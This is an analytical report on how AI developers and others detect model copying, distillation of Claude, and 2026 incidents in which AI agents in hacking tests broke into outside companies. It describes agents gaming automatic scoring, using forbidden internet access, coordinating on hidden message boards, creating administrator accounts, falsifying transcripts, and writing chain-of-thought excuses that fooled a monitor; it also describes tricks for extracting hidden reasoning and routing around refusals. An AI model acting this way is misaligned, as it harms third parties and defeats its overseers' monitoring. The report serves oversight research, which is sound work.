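On 1 January 2026, Ko Suk-hyun, chief executive of the South Korean start-up Sionic AI, accused another start-up, Upstage, of copying GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, to make its own Solar Open 100B. Upstage had entered Solar Open 100B in a government competition for models that Korean companies had trained from scratch. KoreaTechDesk reports that Ko's evidence was a similarity of 96.8% between certain weights in the two models.

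Those weights belonged to LayerNorm, a component that keeps the numbers passing through a network within a steady range. Ko had used cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. LayerNorm weights usually start at 1 and stay positive, so any two such lists point in roughly the same direction. If two unrelated lists both average 1 and their entries typically differ from 1 by about 0.18, their cosine similarity is 96.8%. A fairer test subtracts each list's average before comparing them. Upstage said it had done this and found no shared pattern.

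The day after the accusation, Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, presented training logs and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) to about 70 people from industry and government. Digital Today reports that about 2,000 more watched online. In the logs, the model predicted text very badly at first and improved over three months, as expected if its weights had started as random numbers. A model that began with Zhipu's weights would have predicted text well from the start. Logs are easy to forge, but a series of working checkpoints would be much harder to fake.

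Some of Kim's arguments were weaker. He pointed out that the disputed weights made up only 0.0004% of the model and said the other 99.9996% was therefore completely different, which doesn't follow. His comparison of vocabularies was more useful, though still indirect. He said that related models generally share more than 70% of their tokens, but only about 80,000 of Solar's 196,000 tokens (41%) also appeared in the other model's vocabulary.

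Ko apologised on 3 January. He said he had thought it right to raise the matter quickly, before checking it further, according to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*. The government still planned to verify the model itself.

The company under suspicion settled this case with its own private record, and its defence didn't depend on Zhipu AI. A training record may therefore be at least as useful for proving a developer's own innocence as for catching someone else. If Huawei has a similar record for Pangu, publishing it could help settle that dispute too.

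### An unnamed base model

Cursor, a company that makes programming software, launched a model called Composer 2 on 19 March 2026. The announcement presented the model as Cursor's own and didn't mention that Cursor had built it on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Users soon asked which model Composer 2 was based on, and reports named Kimi.

Moonshot confirmed the connection the next day. In its statement, which Willison (2026) reproduces, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor had access to Kimi through an "authorized commercial partnership" with the hosting company Fireworks AI. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports that a Cursor employee said the base model accounted for roughly a quarter of the pretraining, the long first phase of training. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi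 Tech* reports that one of Cursor's founders called the omission "a miss".

This case involved no theft for Moonshot to detect or stop, but it shows why a developer's silence is hard to interpret. The developer may not have noticed a derivative model, or it may have agreed to one and seen no need to announce it.

### Copies that nobody recognised

Curious users could examine all six models because somebody had published them or was selling access to them. They couldn't have examined stolen weights that a thief ran only on a private machine. The copiers in these cases were also easy to catch because their models kept traces of the originals, such as an unchanged configuration file or a rare skill. We therefore can't infer much about copies in general from how quickly most of these cases ended, and we can't tell from the discovered cases whether ten or ten thousand unacknowledged copies exist.

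Even most public models go unchecked. In *modelDNA*, Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) put the number of model repositories on Hugging Face at 2.9 million in July 2026 and cite an earlier finding that over 60% of models there don't say which model they derive from. Most of these omissions are probably innocent, because the field is optional, but with so many of them a hidden copy doesn't stand out. Bin Adil and Aamir observe that the Pangu and Llama3-V disputes were each investigated only because someone with the right skills was willing to spend a weekend on it.

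Their tool is meant to make such checks routine. It compares a small sample of a model's weights with those of 37 well-known base models, which takes about two minutes on a laptop. In a test on 15 models whose makers had documented their origins, it found all 13 true relationships and raised no false alarms among 107 unrelated pairs. These results are encouraging, but a test this small can't rule out a false positive rate of nearly 3%. Bin Adil and Aamir consider a false accusation worse than a missed copy, so they designed the tool to give no verdict when the evidence is unclear. Like any comparison of weights, it can't examine a closed model or detect distillation.

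Outsiders can test which model some closed services use by querying them. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) compares how often models give each possible one-token answer. The researchers found that Palmyra X5, which Writer markets as its own model, was statistically indistinguishable from an open-weight Qwen3 model. The distance between the two was 0.141, compared with a median of 0.140 between two samples from the same model. The researchers say the finding concerns outputs, not anyone's intentions. An undisclosed licence like Cursor's or a mistake in routing requests could produce the same result.

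The method also misses publicly known relationships. Nvidia openly based one of its Nemotron models on Llama 3.3, but the model's answers were closer to those of Qwen models than to those of any Llama model. The researchers attribute this to heavy further training. A company that trains a copied model this much for ordinary commercial reasons could unintentionally hide its origin from this test.

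| Case | Who noticed first | What settled it | Did only a developer have the evidence? | Time taken | What the original developer could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 2023 | Anyone who saw the link on 4chan | The leaked files, offered under the model's own name | No | None | Ask websites to remove copies |
| miqu, 2024 | Users who tested the model | Confirmation by Mistral's chief executive | Yes, though users had already guessed | A few days | Probably pursue the customer |
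| Llama3-V, 2024 | Chinese internet users | Matching files, and a skill and errors learned from unpublished data | Partly | 5 days | Apply public pressure, which led to an apology and withdrawal |
| Pangu, 2025 | An anonymous group | Nothing both sides accept, though two comparisons of weights point to Qwen | No | 4 days from release to accusation | Ask for credit |
| Solar Open, 2026 (false alarm) | The head of another start-up | Upstage's training logs and checkpoints | Yes, the accused developer | 2 days from accusation to apology | Nothing, as the evidence pointed to independent training |
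| Composer 2, 2026 | Users | Confirmation by Moonshot and Cursor | Both companies could confirm it | 1 day from launch to Moonshot's statement | Nothing to stop, as the use was authorised |

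## What developers learn from their own usage logs

Outsiders identified miqu and Composer 2 because they could try the models themselves. Only the developer of a closed model can see how other people use it, and it may notice that a customer is breaking the rules long before the results reach the public.

### From single requests to a pattern

A company that hosts a model has each user's prompts, along with the account's sign-up details and payment method, the network address and time of each request, and metadata (technical details that the user's software sends with the request).

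In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of secretly distilling Claude by collecting its answers to train their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives an example of the prompts involved, which asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its reasoning. An honest customer could easily have written it, but it becomes suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

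Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is roughly 700 per account, which a busy programmer could match, so watching each account separately would have caught little. The company therefore looked for links between accounts. Those it tied to DeepSeek sent synchronised requests in identical patterns and shared payment methods.

Anthropic compared network addresses, metadata and servers to work out who was behind the accounts. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Anthropic used metadata to trace accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek, and found metadata that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. MiniMax's activity matched its public product plans, and when Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic saw this activity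 before MiniMax released the model it was training.

If Anthropic describes this evidence accurately, it is strong. But the company described only the kinds of evidence it had and didn't publish the records, so outsiders can't check the attribution. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accused and supports the export controls that limit their access to chips.

### How much got through

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes further campaigns by seven Chinese companies. The table compares its counts with those from February.

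| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
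| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count | – |
| SenseTime | – | No count | – |

The counts cover periods too different for ranking the companies. Anthropic attributed about 80 times as many exchanges to DeepSeek in two weeks of July as in its whole February count. Either DeepSeek was sending far more requests or Anthropic had become better at recognising them, and the figures don't show which.

Anthropic hasn't said when it first noticed each campaign, so outsiders can't calculate how much querying came before detection. A US government advisory from September dates DeepSeek's campaigns to late 2024 and Moonshot's to mid-2025. If that is right, DeepSeek's campaigns began more than a year before Anthropic publicly accused it, though Anthropic may have known earlier.

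The Alibaba case gives the best idea of what happens after detection. Freifeld (2026), in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, reports that Anthropic wrote to two US senators on 10 June, describing 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, or about 640,000 a day. The later count of 151 million covers May to July, so the two overlap. Even if all 28.8 million fell in the overlap, that leaves at least 122 million for the eight weeks after 5 June, or about 2.2 million a day. Unless the June count missed many exchanges, Alibaba's daily rate of querying more than tripled after Anthropic discovered it.

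Alibaba had been using a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, with disposable email addresses and connections routed through home internet addresses. When Anthropic banned them, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Commercial resellers run such pools for many customers, and one network managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. The resellers mix distillation requests with unrelated ones, which makes the pattern harder to see.

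People whose requests are blocked also learn which methods work. One company sent over 12,000 test requests, each with a different trick for getting Claude to reveal its full reasoning. Most failed, but the company then used the successful tricks in a larger campaign.

Some defences did have an effect, although one moved part of the problem to a competitor. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to collect answers about cybersecurity from Claude Fable, gave up because of that model's safeguards, and switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model.

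Anthropic also changed what a distiller could collect by returning a coded reference instead of Claude's raw reasoning. Claude can use the reference to look up the reasoning later in the conversation. Moonshot and DeepSeek got around this by saving the reference, opening a new session and prompting Claude to turn the reference back into text. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new API accounts from editing the messages that come before the reasoning, because such edits are a common way to make Claude reveal it.

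A company can get Claude's outputs without querying Claude. SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. Ordinary users had reached Claude through an intermediary, which logged their conversations and sold them. Anthropic could ban every SenseTime account without affecting this supply.

### The government advisory and the replies

In an advisory on 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The advisory covers models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, so no single developer could see all of the alleged distillation in its own logs. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the advisory accuses Moonshot by itself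 of using 18 different models.

The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* notes that the agencies were cautious about Beijing's role, describing the campaigns as "likely with Chinese government awareness". The advisory supports Anthropic's account but is probably not fully independent of it, since the agencies must have got much of their information from the companies whose models were queried.

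The agencies also suggested that developers subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers without telling them. The Next Web objects that a customer flagged by mistake would get worse answers and have no way to know. Suppose a service has 10 million accounts, 25,000 of them fraudulent, and its detector catches 90% of the fraudulent accounts while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the honest ones. The detector would flag 22,500 fraudulent accounts and about 10,000 honest ones. Anthropic hasn't published the error rates of its detectors.

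Most of the accused companies have said little. TechInformed reported that none of the three companies named in February had responded publicly. Alibaba did not immediately answer Reuters in June, and none of the six companies in the advisory replied to requests for comment. A Chinese embassy spokesman called the advisory's allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. China's Ministry of Commerce had rejected similar claims in the summer. According to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, the ministry also called distillation widespread in both countries, and DW quotes the ministry's claim that many American companies had distilled Chinese models.

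Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 to make Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in mid-July. 华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼* reports the reply of a Moonshot employee, Randy Xia, who said that Fable had come out on 1 July, so the company would have had only 15 days to research, distil, train and release a frontier model. But Freifeld writes that Anthropic disabled access to its latest Fable model after new government restrictions on 12 June, so customers must have had access before July. Moonshot could also have trained most of K3 first and added Claude's answers near the end.

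A Moonshot manager, Huang Zhenxin, had denied rumours of distillation the day before the accusation and credited K3's performance to an original architecture. According to *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026), even Dean Ball, an OpenAI strategist who had criticised K3's release, accepted that distillation couldn't explain how good it was. This doesn't settle the matter either, because a company can design a new architecture and still train it partly on Claude's answers.

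Researchers interviewed for *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) pointed to the lack of evidence that K3 learned from Fable. Anthropic's September report supplied more evidence, alleging that Moonshot had secretly passed its own customers' requests to Claude and saved some of the answers for training. But its account of Moonshot doesn't mention Fable, and it says the vast majority of requests in one ten-day period went to Claude Opus. The public evidence that Moonshot queried Claude is therefore much stronger than the evidence that K3 learned from Fable.

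### Looking for the teacher in a finished model

Logs can show that a company collected answers, but not what it did with them. To prove distillation, a developer has to find traces of it in the finished model. Comparing weights doesn't work, because a distilled model has its own weights.

In *Who Taught You That?*, Somin Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tried to identify a student model's teacher from the student's writing. Shared words and phrases were unreliable clues. Sequences of parts of speech, such as an adjective followed by two nouns, worked better because students reproduced their teachers' sentence patterns. The method assumes that the investigator has a short list of possible teachers that includes the true one, which is a lot to assume if a company has mixed answers from 18 models.

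Another way to look for distillation is to get a model to misstate its identity. In *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025), Sunbowen Lee and colleagues tried this with trick prompts and also measured how closely models' answers resembled those of a GPT model. They found high degrees of distillation in most well-known models, but not in Claude, Gemini or the Chinese model Doubao. However, many web pages contain text written by chatbots, so a model may call itself ChatGPT just because its developer trained it on those pages.

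Qin Shi and colleagues (2025) built a test for distillation in *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models*. It needs the student's weights but only query access to the teacher, so both the developer and an outsider could use it. They tested it on models that classify or generate images, so it's unclear how well it would work on chatbots. The Stemma experiments included distilled language models, but their overall detection rate also covers fine-tuned and merged copies, which keep much more of the original model.

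A watermark might give the developer an advantage here, since a student model can learn the mark along with the answers. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Tom Sander and colleagues (2024) detected the mark in an open-weight student even when only 5% of its training text carried it. An unrelated model would produce such a result less than once in 100,000 trials. But in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, Leyi Pan and colleagues (2025) found ways to remove an inherited watermark. One of them cancels the mark as the student generates text and leaves what it has learned intact.

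The Claude answers that Alibaba and the others collected up to July probably don't carry Anthropic's text watermark, which came later. If a model was trained on those answers, no published method could yet prove it from the model alone with anything like the certainty that the training-order test gives for copied weights.

### Misuse across several services

Developers use the same kinds of records against fraud, hacking and propaganda. OpenAI, for example, has banned accounts behind covert influence campaigns several times since 2024.

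If a propagandist uses ChatGPT to forge a leaked document, OpenAI's logs could show the drafting, but an investigator would need other sources to find out where the document ended up. The logs also couldn't show what the propagandist wrote with another company's model before or after being banned from ChatGPT.

A single company can have an incomplete view of an operation even while it is running. In April, Anthropic uncovered a dating fraud in which a studio in China used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on over 20 dating apps. In two weeks, these invented people chatted with at least 25,000 users, who were told that everyone on the apps was human. Another company's model suggested replies for the real people the studio had hired to make video calls, and a third model produced profile pictures.

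The instructions to Claude looked like an ordinary role-playing app's, and no single conversation revealed the business model. But the studio had also used Claude to build the apps, which presumably helped Anthropic see what the conversations were for. Anthropic shared its findings with the other AI companies, since each company had records of only its own part.

Some business customers have "zero data retention" arrangements, under which the AI company agrees not to store their prompts and answers. In May, Anthropic investigated a platform that gave virologists in unsupported countries access to Claude through a zero-data-retention service. One request concerned making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. A classifier blocked the request as it came in, and Anthropic banned the associated accounts, but the operator was back within days.

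A different problem arises when someone steals a customer's login details, because the thief's requests arrive under the customer's name. In one case, a hacker used a stolen API key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

### Running the service or building the model

Almost everything in these investigations came from operating a service. Payment details and network addresses don't depend on how Anthropic trained Claude. Just Security recounts that in 2024 Microsoft's researchers noticed people with suspected links to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's API, though Microsoft hadn't built the models. Moonshot could likewise read its customers' requests and Claude's answers because its service sat between them and Claude.

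A developer that lets another company sell access to its model may be unable to tell who is using it. The September advisory describes intermediaries that remove identifying metadata before passing requests on. If a developer publishes its model's weights, each company that hosts the model has the logs for its own customers, and the developer has none.

Having built the model helps a developer more with responding to a problem than with detecting it. Anthropic could retrain Claude, hide its reasoning and add a watermark, while a reseller could only filter requests or close accounts. Developers can also search records that don't involve customers, such as the internal test transcripts that Anthropic scanned for break-ins.

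No one knows how much abuse developers catch through their logs. Anthropic reports that it banned 832 accounts between March 2025 and March 2026 for violating its rules on cyber misuse. That would be 89% of the violating accounts if it missed 100, but 8% if it missed 10,000. Its September report describes its cases as the most notable and novel, so they aren't representative even of the abuse Anthropic found. An independent team could get a better estimate by misusing a service in agreed ways, without warning the staff who monitor it, and counting how many attempts the staff notice.

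People who expect a company to catch them can also switch to other models. After Anthropic's bans, the developer of the virology platform changed it to send biology prompts to more permissive models, and wrote a test to check that prompts Claude would normally refuse no longer reached Claude. Anthropic found out because he had used Claude to write much of the code. If he had written it with an open-weight model on his own computer, no AI company would have had a record of it.

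## Who noticed when AI models broke into outside systems in 2026

Developers' records also cover their own tests, where no reseller or stolen password can hide who is using the model. In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta broke into other organisations' computers during tests of their hacking skills. In these tests, a model has to break into a practice target, and the developer turns off some safeguards to see what it can do. The developers hadn't meant the models to have free internet access. They had the weights, the logs and the power to stop the tests, so their edge should be largest in these cases.

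### Warnings before the Hugging Face attack

Two OpenAI models took part in the July attack on Hugging Face, with many separate agents running on each. According to OpenAI's technical report, most of the activity came from a research model that the company never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available, played a smaller part.

| Date in 2026 | At OpenAI | At Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
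| 26 May | A team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | – |
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to a hacking test, which they allow to continue | – |
| 5 July | After a second alert, staff find that agents have taken over an internal server, and take it offline | – |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume | – |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again | – |
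| 11–13 July | – | Agents break into live systems; Hugging Face detects them and cuts off their access |
| 16 July | – | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing which model was behind it |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack affected OpenAI's data | – |
| 19 July | A new alert leads staff to stop the tests | – |
| 20 July | Staff find Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | Hugging Face confirms that it had already replaced two of them |
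| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part in the attack | – |
| 23 July | Staff report that they have shut down the whole model family | – |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model and its derivatives | – |
| 29 July | Staff find and shut down another checkpoint from the family | – |

In June, OpenAI's monitoring produced an alert, and staff traced it to the right test. They also found that agents were using a shared server to post messages to each other. The on-call staff still advised that there was no need to stop the test.

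The July alert led to stronger action, but the tests were running again two days later. OpenAI says the leaders in charge of detecting and responding to incidents didn't yet know about the message board or understand why the agents' communication mattered. Different people in the company had seen parts of the problem since May, but nobody had connected what they had seen.

OpenAI claims that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the agents often wrote openly about cheating on their tasks. But OpenAI made the claim after studying the incident, and it gives no false positive rate. An earlier alert would have helped only if the people who received it had acted differently from those on call in June. The new rule that staff must pause an activity unless they can quickly rule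 out a problem may therefore matter as much as the better monitoring.

### What the victim could see

Hugging Face noticed the attack without knowing anything about the models. It uses a language model to find events in its security records that might be connected. This system flagged the intrusion, and Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, about two days after they first extracted information from its live systems. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches somebody within minutes on any day. Most of the attack took place over a weekend, so the old alerts may have delayed its response.

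Hugging Face also used AI to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of the usual days. It first tried leading models that were available only through their developers' services. This meant submitting large numbers of real attack commands, and the services' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Zhipu, and ran it on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials and the attack records in-house.

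The developers' control over their hosted models hindered the people investigating an attack. Outside researchers who later examined the incident at OpenAI's invitation ran into the same kind of filter on GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI turned it off for them. Hugging Face had no arrangement for getting filters turned off when it needed one.

In its disclosure, Hugging Face wrongly suggested that the attacker had used either a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight model. Fingerprints couldn't have corrected the mistake, because Hugging Face had a record of the agents' actions but no suspect model to query. Only OpenAI could have recognised the main model from that record, since the model had never been public.

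### How the two companies made the connection

When OpenAI read about the attack on Hugging Face, it didn't realise that its own model had carried it out. It contacted Hugging Face on 17 July only to ask about OpenAI's data. Two days later, agents attacking OpenAI's internal systems triggered an alert. This was a separate attack, and staff at first saw no link between the two.

OpenAI found the link to Hugging Face on 20 July in an outside storage account where the agents had kept files, including Hugging Face credentials. When OpenAI passed on the credentials, Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them during its own investigation. It had also found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server.

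The companies matched passwords, an account and a server name, as investigators might after any hack. This evidence had nothing to do with how OpenAI had built the model, and each company had part of it. Hugging Face might eventually have traced the server name to OpenAI without help. OpenAI might have taken longer if its agents hadn't also attacked OpenAI's own systems and set off an alert.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to realise that its models were responsible, and that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI by then. Dates that OpenAI published later put this discovery nine days after the first breach of Hugging Face and eight weeks after a team saw an agent using the message board in May.

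### Ten days to stop a model family

On 19 July, OpenAI's staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the alert, and by the next day they had blocked anyone from starting new ones. Staff reported on 23 July that everything using the model family was shut down, but OpenAI did not stop further training and use of the main model until 25 July, and the last known checkpoint kept running until 29 July.

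Even on its own servers, OpenAI could stop only the copies it knew about. A company that trains many versions of a model needs an up-to-date list of where each one is running.

Switching off a model also does not undo the changes it has made. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model regained administrator access to an OpenAI server using material that earlier agents had left there. OpenAI's staff had to remove 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disable 311 file stores that agents had used for messages.

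Hugging Face had protected itself a week earlier by shutting the agents out, which required no control over the models. It may also have been lucky, because many of the agents' runs had already ended on 12 July for reasons outside reviewers couldn't establish.

### An outside review of the attack

Those reviewers were two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that their 91-page analysis and OpenAI's 37-page report both came out on 26 August.

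The team spent six days at OpenAI. It read about 1,300 transcripts, mostly with the help of AI. Each transcript records one agent's actions and chain of thought. The team also had more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on the research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

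OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to steal the test's solutions, but METR found that the agents seemed more interested in learning how the automatic scoring worked so that they could fool it. Many of the agents had already concluded that their tasks were impossible. This matters for prevention, because hiding the solutions better wouldn't remove the motive to fool the scoring.

More access improved the review. METR planned to spend two days on it and had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the reviewers pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them nearly 1,200 transcripts from a broader search, including some the reviewers already had. METR says it revised its findings substantially as a result.

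OpenAI limited the review to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out both the sighting in May and the alert on 19 July. The agreement also excluded OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation. So the review is good evidence about what the agents did, but it doesn't independently confirm OpenAI's account of what its staff noticed and when.

METR also acknowledges that it made some judgement calls in drafting and redacting the report to avoid discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in, though it stands by its conclusions. Because there was so much text to read, the reviewers relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. The model made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. The reviewers noticed no deliberate lies, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed them.

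The records were mostly trustworthy, but agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts, in small tests that were easy to spot.

### Anthropic searches its old tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check whether its own models had done anything similar. Anthropic began the check on 23 July and stopped all its hacking tests the same day. The next day, it found that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations in six of 141,006 test runs, or about one in 23,500 (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026).

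The earliest of these incidents happened in April, so Anthropic had overlooked the evidence in its own records for about three months. It told the victims on 27 July. The two it could reach by then hadn't noticed anything.

An outsider had noticed part of one incident. Claude Mythos 5 had published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public source of add-on software for the programming language Python, and PyPI's automatic security system removed it in less than an hour. The removal protected later users but didn't alert Anthropic, and PyPI had no apparent way to tell that the package came from an AI model in a test.

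The July search missed a batch of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. To disclose the incidents quickly, Anthropic had used an AI agent to find the relevant records instead of checking everything. It discovered the gap in August while collecting transcripts to share with METR. The missing batch contained a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into a third party's computer. Anthropic had held the record for about seven months and might have missed it for longer if it had not been preparing for an outside review.

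Anthropic then ran a much wider search, which it describes in its September assessment of the incidents. The search covered about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude reviewed these, which would have taken a person more than 75 working years at a minute per transcript.

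The search found all four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is reassuring, but finding four cases that were already known is a weak test of how well the search would find unknown ones. It also couldn't flag misbehaviour that left no sign of internet access. A further incident wasn't part of the assessment because the UK AI Security Institute had reported it from its own testing of Mythos 5.

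As far as Anthropic's account shows, nobody intervened during any of the four incidents, although each run lasted between 10 and 34 hours. The Mythos 5 session timed out, and Opus 4.7 lost access to its target. The early version of Opus 4.6 ran out of tokens after trying eight times to abandon the task with a command that didn't work because Anthropic had misconfigured the test. Live monitoring for repeated attempts to quit might have led someone to intervene.

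An internal research model was the only one that stopped its attack after recognising that the victim was a real company. When Anthropic reran the model from that point, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so the original outcome may have been luck.

### When the chain of thought misleads the monitor

Anthropic also tested whether its existing safeguards and monitors would have caught the first three incidents. The table shows the share of the model's steps that each would have flagged or blocked.

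| Safeguard or monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters against hacking requests | Over 40% | Over 40% | Over 40% |
| Automatic check on risky actions by Claude's programming tool | 66% | 55% | 7% |
| Later review of transcripts, including the chain of thought | About 1% | About 50% | Some, mainly because the model wrote about the harm it caused |
| The same review without the chain of thought | About 50% | – | – |

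The filters did well, but that is little evidence that they can spot a misbehaving agent. They react to any hacking, including the kind these tests require, so Anthropic turns them off during such tests.

More surprisingly, the monitor flagged about fifty times as many of Mythos 5's actions when it saw only the actions and not the chain of thought. In its chain of thought, the model kept writing that it was in a simulation, which led the monitor to conclude that nobody could get hurt. Access to a model's reasoning can therefore make detection worse when the reasoning contains excuses for what the model is doing.

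OpenAI's agents wrote plainly in their chains of thought about trying to cheat, so a monitor that reads those chains has a good chance of catching them. A developer can't assume that its next model will do the same. Running the monitor both with and without the chain of thought would be a simple precaution. Anthropic says its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in these incidents, but it built them after finding the incidents.

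### What inside access added to the diagnosis

Anthropic initially said in July that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. A contractor's test environment had internet access by mistake, but Claude was told it had none. Claude therefore assumed that real companies were part of the exercise, an assumption Anthropic called arguably reasonable.

In September, it largely withdrew that explanation. It now thought the models had read the evidence in a biased way and pursued their tasks recklessly. It also regretted making strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude had written.

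Much of the evidence for the new view came from the transcripts and from rerunning the models. Anthropic separately showed each piece of evidence from the incident to fresh copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled evidence as real in about 1% of its actions.

The researchers also edited the transcript just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the malicious package. When they strengthened the signs that the target was real, the model wrote that it might be real in 88% of reruns, up from about 11%. But it went ahead about 45% of the time with or without the stronger signs. Only an explicit statement that the server was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by that route. If Mythos 5 had simply misunderstood its situation, better evidence should have changed its behaviour more.

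An outsider could attempt such experiments with a transcript and enough access to the model. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others can build on its analysis. But someone who submitted it through the ordinary service would probably trigger the anti-hacking filters, which reacted to the opening instructions alone.

Access to the model's weights added less. Anthropic used a tool that turns a network's internal activity into written descriptions and looked at 234 steps in which Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated. In 44 of those steps (19%), the description indicated that the surroundings were real. This might mean that the model had doubts it didn't write down. But the tool's descriptions can be false, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence. Its researchers trust reading the chain of thought and asking the model questions more.

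Anthropic found a partial answer in its training record, which outsiders couldn't have done. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with extra tasks meant to teach behavior such as accepting failure when a task was impossible. It released the other version, partly because its employees found it more usable. After the incidents, Anthropic went back to a copy saved midway through training and trained it with a wider set of such tasks. In simulated tests, the retrained model's median score for biased reasoning was 2 on a scale from 1 (best) to 10, compared with 4 for the released model.

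Anthropic now thinks it was a mistake to leave those tasks out, but it still hasn't found a single root cause. Milder forms of biased reasoning appeared throughout training and didn't become more common as training went on, so training wasn't obviously rewarding them. Anthropic couldn't fully explain what had happened, even though it had the weights, the training data, the saved copies and the people who made the model.

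OpenAI also found possible contributing causes in its records. Its hacking test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model and found that attempts to probe off-limits systems had become more common. In some cases, training had rewarded these attempts because they led to a correct result.

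OpenAI couldn't offer METR the kind of experiments that Anthropic ran, because it had locked the research model away after the attack. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use the model either. This was a sensible way to contain the model, but it made the model harder to study. A developer could avoid some of this tradeoff by keeping one copy in a secure environment for investigators.

Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate its four incidents, with access to transcripts and employees for an initial eight weeks. As of early December 2026, METR doesn't appear to have published its findings, so the account of who knew what at Anthropic still comes almost entirely from the company itself.

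### Google and Meta

On 5 August, two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, Meta disclosed a similar incident involving its model Muse Spark. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that the model had broken into another company's systems during a hacking test. Gold's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* quotes a Meta spokesperson, who blamed the model's internet access on an error by Irregular, a company that tests AI models.

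Willison (2026) recounts that Google's Gemini hacked three companies in May during a test that Irregular ran, and that Google confirmed the hacks in September.

Neither company's public statements make clear who noticed first or how. Irregular had also provided the test environment in Anthropic's incidents. A contractor that works for several developers may be better placed than any of them to notice a mistake that affects them all, but only if it watches the tests closely. Anthropic says that it or Irregular could have found the problem sooner by reviewing transcripts or network records more closely.

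| Developer | Who noticed first | What gave it away | Time until somebody noticed |
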